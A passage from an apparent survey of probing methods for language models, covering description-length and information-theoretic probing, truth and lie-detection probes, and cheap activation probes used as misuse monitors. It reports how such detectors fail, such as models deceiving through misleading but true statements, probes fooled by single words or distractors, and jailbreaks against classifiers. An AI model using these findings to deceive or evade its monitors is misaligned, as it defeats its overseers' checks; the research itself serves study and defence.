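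In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture and on a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the weights are likely to be before training.
2. Alice trains the probe to find a range of acceptable values for each weight instead of a single number.
3. Alice pays for each weight according to how far its range departs from the prior. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can stay close to the prior and costs almost nothing, while one that needs a precise value costs many bits.
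4. Alice adds the cost of the labels, given the probe.

Training minimises the whole sum:

codelength = KL(weights after training ‖ prior) + expected cost of the labels

A hidden unit that costs more bits than it saves drops out along the way.

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed, so that they will get identical probes from identical data.
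2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
3. Both train a probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the data.
4. Both train again on everything sent so far. They repeat this with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels.

Here labels that follow a complex rule take more bits to encode because the early probes predict them badly. For example, 1,000 binary labels might be split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the labels follow a simple pattern, the second block might take 0.5 bits per label and the third only 0.1, for a total of 310 bits. If the probe has to memorise the labels, those blocks might take 0.9 and 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 670. After training on all 1,000 labels, the two probes could still have similar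 accuracy.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data, with the real part-of-speech tags and with the random control tags. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a design with low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word vectors, and codelengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
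|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracy differs by less than six points between real and random tags. But the random tags take 470 kilobits to send, about half a bit per tag, while the real tags take 85 kilobits, about a tenth of a bit per tag. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but their code is still longer.

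The variational code also produced probes of different sizes. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Description length accounts for both probe size and the amount of training data, which Hewitt and Liang, and Zhang and Bowman, had adjusted by hand.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The random seed determined whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy, but layer 1 always had the shorter code. In a separate comparison on part-of-speech tags from another dataset, a trained ELMo was only slightly more accurate than one with random weights above the word vectors (97.8% against 95.7%), but its online code was about a third shorter (192 kilobits against 294).

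Description length and selectivity can still disagree. For the real tags, the first layer has the shorter code, in line with the original ELMo study, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were more selective on the second layer. Subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength would also favour the second layer, by 509 to 385, because random tags are harder to learn from that layer. The disagreement comes from the subtraction, so resolving it depends on whether difficulty with random tags should count in a layer's favour.

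Voita and Titov also show that mutual information limits how far any probe can compress the labels. Their measure reflects both that limit and the effort needed to reach it. A representation that gave every sentence its own integer would score badly, because a probe trained on some sentences would have no basis for predicting the labels of others.

Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. The variational code depends on the prior, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, warn that a researcher can always adjust the prior to favour certain probes. The online code depends on the probe's architecture and training procedure. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, add that the total description length keeps growing with the dataset, so it never converges to a single value for a representation.

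### Information that a given probe can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what the reader can compute. Its example is an opponent's encrypted messages that someone has intercepted. By the ordinary definition, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt them, even though a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

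They therefore choose a family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. H_V(*T*|*R*) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach with the representation, and H_V(*T*) is the lowest it can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(*R* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T*|*R*)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the family of functions a probe may use, contains every possible function. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and a calculation such as decryption can create usable information. BERT can also create it by turning words into vectors from which a linear probe can extract the grammar.

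Pimentel and colleagues consider a linear probe a poor instrument for measuring mutual information, whereas Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of a linear probe as a debatable hypothesis about the form in which the model stores a property.

They also applied the framework to the question Hewitt and Liang had reopened about ELMo's layers. One probe received only the context-free word vector, and another received it together with the vector from a deeper layer. The difference in their performance measures what the deeper layer adds, without penalizing the layer for discarding information about the word. With the older method of subtracting a separate baseline, the first layer scored 0.20 bits on part of speech and the second scored 0.16. With the new method, they scored 0.22 and 0.20. So the first layer makes more syntax available to a linear probe, but much of its apparent advantage came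 from being closer to the input words.

Pimentel and Cotterell revised the 2020 position in another way. They measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. The amount starts at zero and, with enough data and a suitable probe, approaches the mutual information, but it can be negative along the way. With few examples of English dependency labels, the probe overfitted to vectors from BERT and similar models and predicted worse than if it had ignored them, while fastText's vectors helped. Under this measure, a representation is good if the extractable information rises quickly as examples are added. This gives Pimentel a definition of ease of extraction, which the earlier paper had left to others.

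### Neither simplicity nor accuracy alone

*Pareto Probing* tests what happens when researchers pursue only simplicity or only accuracy in a probe. With the simplest possible probe, the best representation for part-of-speech labelling is a plain code for the identity of each word, because such a probe can use little else. The paper calls the conclusion that this code contains more linguistic structure than BERT "a nonsensical result". Researchers who pursue only accuracy learn about the sentence rather than the representation.

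The paper proposes training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity, keeping each probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. On part-of-speech tagging, fixed word vectors still came out ahead of BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The authors suspected that the task was too easy and tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. On a measure of the area under the curve, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40. Pimentel and Cotterell later disputed the call for harder tasks, because part-of-speech tagging also separated the representations when training data was scarce.

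The same problem has come up in newer work on identifying the algorithm a model runs. Researchers map a model's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, swap parts of the activations between inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most use linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm. On the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, their maps matched language models with random weights to the algorithm 100% of the time. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The result extends the dispute beyond probes to a method that was supposed to provide the causal evidence probes lack.

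Barez and colleagues still list probe complexity as an interpretation problem in 2026 and advise researchers to prefer simple probes, compare them with probes on random representations, and consider description length. Some researchers combine the controls. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses the online code with a control task. The expected result for a good probe is a shorter code for the real labels but not for the random ones.

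### The best probe and the best detector

People who build detectors also try many classifiers and keep the one that does best on held-out data, and they have no reason to penalise a probe for learning the task. *Pareto Probing* similarly describes the search for the most accurate probe as ordinary language-processing research aimed at building a good tagger.

When a researcher replaces a linear probe with a deep network and the lower bound on mutual information rises from 0.7 to 0.8 bits, the researcher has a better estimate of what the representation contains, but the representation has not changed. Error rates, however, are properties of a detector and its threshold, so they themselves change when an operator replaces a linear detector with a deep network.

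An operator cannot choose a probe by cross-entropy alone either. Cross-entropy averages over all the examples, while the TPR at an FPR of 1% is the share of harmful texts that score higher than 99% of the harmless ones. A probe can therefore have lower cross-entropy than another and still catch fewer harmful texts at that FPR.

Injectivity is also of limited help to the operator. It guarantees that the activations preserve any information in the text about a harmful request, but not that a probe within the operator's compute budget can find it. For a monitor, a more complex probe is worth using if it prevents enough errors to justify the extra computation.

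## The view that accurate detection shows what a model knows

A language model can write a false sentence even when its activations contain the information needed to correct it. A probe that extracted this information could warn users, and it might also show that the model knew the sentence was false. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, and offered them both as a way to warn users and as evidence of what models know. The models they studied are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still infer what a model knows from accurate detection.

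The inference goes from a detection claim, that a classifier correctly labels new statements as true or false, to an encoding claim, that the model's activations represent truth and, in many versions, what the model itself believes. This step needs an argument, because a classifier can also label statements correctly by using another property that correlates with truth in the test data.

### Testing on topics absent from training

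Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the text is likely to continue with a correction, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it may move on to other planets. A model can still write a false sentence, because it produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few truthful ways to finish the sentence.

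They compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. For most topics they started from a table of facts, such as the chemical elements with their atomic numbers, and made false statements by inserting a value from another row. They ran each statement through a model and saved the activations at its last token. Their classifier, a network with three hidden layers, learned from five topics and then labelled statements on the sixth. They repeated this for every topic and for five layers of each model. These are the accuracies in percent for the best layer, where guessing gives about 50:

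| | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Science facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on OPT-6.7b | 81 | 73 | 62 | 61 | 81 | 68 | 71 |
| Probe on Llama 2 7B | 92 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| Same classifier on BERT | 54 | 55 | 56 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 54 |
| OPT-6.7b asked directly, after five examples | 54 | 48 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 51 | 54 |

The strongest part of the case is the test on held-out topics. A classifier could not have learned from labelled statements about cities and companies that "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" is false, so the information must come from the model's activations. This test addresses Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorisation more directly than a control task would. Azaria and Mitchell say that the design forces the classifier to extract the model's "internal belief".

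When trained on randomly shuffled labels, the classifier reached 62.5% accuracy on its training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not memorise every label. This check limits how much of the score memorisation can explain, but it does not show which property of the statements the classifier had found.

The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT wrote itself. Using the best layer, it classified 64% correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. The threshold from the training topics did not suit the model's own sentences, which are the text a lie detector would have to check.

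The labels come from reference works, so a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would still score badly on topics where those beliefs were wrong. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that OPT's training data contained little about elements and most animals. That could explain the low scores on these topics, but so could a probe that reads the activations badly.

### Searching for truth without labels

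People cannot label statements whose truth they do not know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻).
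2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could satisfy the training objective by recognising the last word.
4. Train a linear probe *p* that gives each text a probability of being true. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions.
5. Answer a question with "yes" if the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) is above 0.5.

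The two losses are:

consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe that always answered 0.5 would have a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25. The losses do not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, so the lowest possible accuracy is 50%.

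On ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

CCS also transferred between tasks. When Burns and colleagues trained it only on Amazon product reviews, it averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets. They took this as a sign that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of truth. CCS was trained without labels, so it could not have learned the tasks from people.

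Burns and colleagues also looked for a gap between what a model knows and what it writes. They put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the other models were robust to the misleading examples, and correctly answered examples had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test a case in which a model actively lied, and they warn that CCS can only work if the model evaluates the truth of its input.

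### Statements containing "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one late layer, a supervised probe trained on other topics got 82% of science facts right but only 37% of their negations. Accuracy so far below 50% suggests that the probe often scored a negated statement much like the original. They then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, which raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 57%.

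This failure shows that the probe does not reliably tell true statements from false ones when they are negated. It also shows that the probe does not read truth, because a probe that did would still work when someone inserts "not". The activations may still encode truth, since a different probe might find it there.

CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a statement and its negation, and it reached very low losses but an accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average should have removed this shortcut, but these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, and such a probe can use differences between the groups that remain after their averages match.

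Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, offered an explanation that would save the encoding claim. A model may represent how closely two things are associated, as well as whether a statement is true. In statements about cities, the two properties coincide until someone adds a negation:

| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
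| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe trained on the first two statements can use either property. Training on all four leaves only truth as a reliable guide.

Marks and Tegmark tested this on three sizes of Llama 2 with short, uncontroversial statements. They first plotted the activations along their directions of greatest variation. In the two larger models, true statements on a single topic separated clearly from false ones, and the direction of separation often matched between topics. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model, as expected if that direction represents truth.

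They then trained linear probes on one dataset and tested them on others. The simplest probe takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the larger models it generalised about as well as logistic regression. Training on statements together with their opposites improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets. In both larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words. These two topics are less alike than cities and companies, so this result is the strongest version of the argument from transfer.

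Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the truth probes were only detecting probable text. They trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely continuations of non-factual text. These did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less probable, as happens with negation. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most probable is France. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability. In a further experiment, shifting activations along the probe directions changed whether the model called a statement true, which is evidence about whether the model uses the information.

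These results answer the objection about negation, at least for larger models and simple statements. The two studies used different models, statements and probes, so the results do not explain why Levinstein and Herrmann gained so little from adding negations. Later tests on reworded statements, such as those in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), reopened the question of how far truth probes transfer.

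### Perfect scores without belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe could label every available statement correctly without detecting truth. Researchers can only label statements they are sure about, and the true ones among these are also commonly believed, easy to verify online or asserted in textbooks. A probe that detects any of these properties would do well on the training and test data. If the labels contain popular errors, a probe for common belief may even score higher than a probe for truth.

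Testing a probe on held-out topics does not rule out that it responds to how easily a statement can be verified, because true statements about animals are as easy to verify as true statements about cities. The probe can still classify uncontroversial statements accurately, but that accuracy does not establish that it tracks truth. This limitation matters most where nobody knows the answer, which is where a reading of the model's knowledge would be most useful. Marks and Tegmark accept the limitation and say that their data cannot separate truth from properties such as "commonly believed".

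Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that the correct answers a probe produces may not be what the model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, yet he does not believe them and buys different shares. A probe can likewise turn information in the activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does. Burns and colleagues' scoring rule would also reverse the uncle's advice, since it keeps whichever reading of the answers is more accurate.

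Even if the detection claim and the encoding claim are both correct, the conclusion about belief does not follow. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for a representation: it must carry information about the property, the system must use it, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy bears directly only on the first condition. They do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. Tracking the truth might help a model predict text, and they think it is largely an empirical question whether models do so.

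### Other features that satisfy the losses

Burns and colleagues had justified CCS by saying that few features other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the losses perfectly. Let *h* be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Now take a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*:

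consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0

This probe answers every question by counting letters, and no probe can have a lower loss. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the losses, shows that any probe can be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss. Levinstein and Herrmann had similarly argued that adding more rules of probability would not single out truth, because the chance that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the chance that it is false or not commonly believed, is also always 1.

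The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they tried to separate positive film reviews from negative ones after adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data had done well on the original prompts, but with the extra words their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The standard methods sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights.

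A more realistic version added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

In another experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but classified other texts correctly. It never stated her opinion of the text to be classified. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. The standard methods mostly stayed correct.

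The consistency loss may also contribute little to CCS's accuracy. One of the standard methods, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which the data varies most and ignores consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that its answers agreed with those of CCS more often than expected by chance. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a version of principal component analysis scored 70.1%, close to CCS's 71.2%.

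Farquhar and colleagues thus show that a probe with low loss does not necessarily detect knowledge. They also show that detection can fail when a text contains a prominent distraction. These results again do not challenge the encoding claim, since logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all their experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues report that Burns had anticipated part of this objection, replying that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead tries to repair CCS with a further normalisation step that removes distracting features. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes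 for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested existing and new methods against three realistic difficulties and found none that was reliable on all of them.

### The inference in later work

Researchers still use Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to measure knowledge. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses the layer with the highest AUROC, scores each answer to a multiple-choice question and treats the scores as signals of "parametric knowledge", or what a model has stored in its weights. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) goes further and describes the 2023 result as evidence of a form of "self-awareness". Azaria and Mitchell measured whether a classifier could label statements, and they did not test for self-awareness with either held-out topics or shuffled labels.

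Using a truth probe as a lie detector also assumes that deception consists of false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. *Did you lie?* tests detectors on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gives evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. When models were prompted to lie, detectors did better on the more capable ones, but every detector that read activations did much worse on models trained to lie. The study concludes that existing detectors cannot support confident claims about when a model is lying, though they may still be useful alongside other tools.

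## The view that a probe should be judged by its errors

A lie detector may be worth running even if it cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs. Someone who operates a language model has to decide which conversations to block or send to a reviewer. To use a detector for this, the operator needs to know how many harmful conversations it catches, how many harmless ones it flags by mistake, and how much it costs to run. The operator can measure all three without settling what the activations mean.

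On this view, researchers who claim that a probe detects something need to compare it with the best rival method on the same data, instead of with random labels or an untrained network. If a language model with a well-written prompt detects break-in requests better than a probe does, the activations may still contain the information, but the case for using the probe is weak unless it needs much less compute.

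### The test on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues ran such a comparison for conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They trained their probes on about 8,000 messages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. For one pair, GPT-4o first described a class that finds a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and another that is losing interest in its compost project, then wrote an anxious question about each. The messages came in four languages and varied in length, tone and style so that the probes would not treat an angry tone, for example, as a sign of high stakes.

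The test data came from six outside datasets, with labels that GPT-4o also supplied. Half the examples in each were high-stakes.

| Test set | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | 604 |
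| Mental Health | Texts about mental health | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

They tried six ways of turning token vectors into one score. Reading only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the highest token score, or the highest average over a window of 40 tokens, did well mainly on the doctors' conversations, perhaps because single words give the stakes away there. The three best designs all used every token. One was a plain average, and another gave more weight to tokens with high scores. The third, the attention probe, learns two vectors, *θ*_q and *θ*_v:

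score = σ(Σ *α*_s (*θ*_v · *h*_s)), where *α*_s = e^(*θ*_q · *h*_s) / Σ_r e^(*θ*_q · *h*_r)

Here *h*_s is the activation vector of token *s*. The vector *θ*_v determines how strongly a token points to high stakes, and *θ*_q determines how much that token counts. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" pointed to high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. If "jammer" has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.2, and "research" has a value of −2 and a weight of 0.8, the weighted sum is −0.8, which σ turns into a score of 0.31.

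McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with language models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the prompted version, a model received the conversation and two possible verdicts, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", and its score was the relative probability it gave to "high-stakes". They wrote four prompts and chose one for each model using separate development data. In the fine-tuned version, they replaced a model's output layer with a classifier and retrained the whole model on the synthetic messages used to train the probes.

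The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets, against 0.929 for the same model when prompted. On the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was slightly ahead, with 0.887 against 0.877. Another table in the paper gives 0.970 and 0.916 for the two prompted models, which would put both ahead of their probes. The figures support the claim that the probes rank conversations well, but they do not show how far the probes trail the best prompted models.

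Every method looks weaker at an FPR of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. If a flag only triggers a closer check, they think an FPR of 20% to 40% could be reasonable, and the probes catch far more at those rates. They therefore recommend using probes as a first filter before a monitor that uses more compute.

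Their argument for probes depends heavily on cost. They estimate it by counting arithmetic operations:

| Monitor | Operations per token | Cost relative to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 16,384 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 billion | 120,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 billion | 980,000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 140 billion | 8.5 million |

The probe uses so little compute because it only multiplies a vector of 8,192 numbers twice for each token. The estimate leaves out the compute used for producing the activations and for training. A company monitoring one model with a probe on another would also have to run the second model.

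A small amount of data from a monitor's deployment setting can improve the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic messages, then on examples from the four datasets that had a development set. As few as 32 of these examples, half of them high-stakes, raised the average AUROC significantly, and with enough examples the probes outperformed the best prompted model. The synthetic messages still helped when 256 real examples were available. But McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra training, so the experiment cannot show which method gains more.

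### What the errors reveal

When a probe is used as a detector, the layer it reads is only a setting. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 because it had done better in an earlier run, although the accuracy of a simple probe peaked at layer 30. The difference would matter to someone trying to locate a concept in the model, but an operator can ignore it because the error rates on the test sets already include its effect.

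Testing on several datasets also showed that the probes did worse than nearly all the language models on the Mental Health set, which McKenzie and colleagues had not used to develop the probes. They write that they do not know why. On Aya Redteaming, which they had also held back, the probes beat every rival except those based on Llama-3.3-70B. Neither result would have been visible in an average over the six sets. An operator who expects many conversations about mental health can reject this probe without knowing why it does poorly on them, but repairing it would probably require an explanation.

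McKenzie and colleagues checked whether the probe did more than recognise words associated with high or low stakes. A classifier that only counted words was right on 88.9% of the training messages, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low. They removed the messages that such words most clearly gave away. A word-based classifier trained on the synthetic messages then did far worse than the attention probe on the outside test sets, so the probe must have used more than word counts.

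Handwritten prompts nevertheless showed that single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. It also missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and its scores fell when a request for ways to harass people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. A developer can learn from these cases, but not from an average score, what to add to the training data.

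### Cheap monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic built separate classifiers to stop people from obtaining dangerous information through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of answering. To find a cheaper method, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* whether detectors that reuse the main model's computation could do the same job.

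Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in disguised forms, some of them absent from training, and 2,500 prompts written by people hired to attack an earlier system. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so the researchers expected more false alarms than in ordinary use.

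One of their probes averages the activations over the whole prompt. Another gives every token a score *s*_t and keeps a moving average, in which each new token counts for half:

*m*_t = 0.5 *s*_t + 0.5 *m*_(t−1)

The prompt's score is the highest value that the moving average *m* reaches. If five tokens in a row score 0.9 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and all the others score 0, the average score is below 0.01, but the moving average reaches 0.87. A third probe is applied to the last token of a question added to ask the model whether the conversation contains harmful biological information. Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier and kept the original for answering users. They compared all these methods with dedicated classifiers of four sizes. The compute for each method is given as a percentage of the compute needed to run the main model.

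| Detector | Cost (%) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average | 0.1 | Worse than a dedicated classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with moving average | 0.1 | Between dedicated classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3 | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About the same as a dedicated classifier costing 25% |

Performance here means the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, with FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, because ordinary AUROC is an unreliable measure of performance at low FPRs. The compute figures for the average and moving-average probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Readers can't rely on the exact savings, but they can trust the order of magnitude, because a probe or a single layer requires much less computation than a separate model.

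Cunningham and colleagues also found that a detector's fit to its training data poorly predicted its errors elsewhere. On prompts from the same source as the training data, the classifiers with retrained layers had much higher losses than fully trained models that performed equally well on the test set. The researchers think these classifiers generalise better because they build on a larger model. Choosing a detector by its loss on familiar data would have meant rejecting an effective one that needs little compute.

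The comparison has a serious gap because the people who wrote the attack prompts were targeting other models and did not know about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers against direct attacks, partly because probes are part of the model under attack. They consider tests against such attacks necessary before anyone uses the methods in a real product.

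*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Anthropic that competes with probes at detecting misuse. Right after Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude responds with the kind of harm involved, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority.

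Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already stored its intermediate results for the conversation and only has to process the added text. McKenzie and colleagues had noted that reusing stored results might reduce the computation needed by their prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which reread the whole conversation. By their formula, a model that processes 100 extra tokens after a conversation of 1,000 needs a tenth of the computation that rereading takes, though still about 850,000 times as much as an attention probe. But self-assessment gives a reviewer a reason for each flag. The 78% cannot be compared with the 43% for McKenzie and colleagues' probe, because the data and the task differ, and the 78% measures agreement with another classifier. Only a test of both methods on the same conversations would show which makes fewer errors.

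### Useful tasks as a test of interpretability

Some researchers apply the same standard to interpretability as a whole, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Much of the field's effort in 2024 went into sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature matches a concept people can understand. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on a task "that can be described without making any reference to interpretability".

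The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The researchers expected that a probe restricted to a few understandable features would pick up fewer accidental cues than an ordinary linear probe, and so do better on new data. The new data came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from training, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters without acting on it.

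The prediction failed. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on further examples from the same source, but it did clearly worse on the new data. When the researchers trained linear probes on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructed vectors, the AUROC on new data fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

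Smith and colleagues do not know what their linear probe detects. It may have found a concept of harmful intent that the sparse autoencoder missed, or it may combine many concepts. Which of these is true would be the central question for a claim about what the representation encodes. They count the result against sparse autoencoders either way. This result and similar findings elsewhere led them to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

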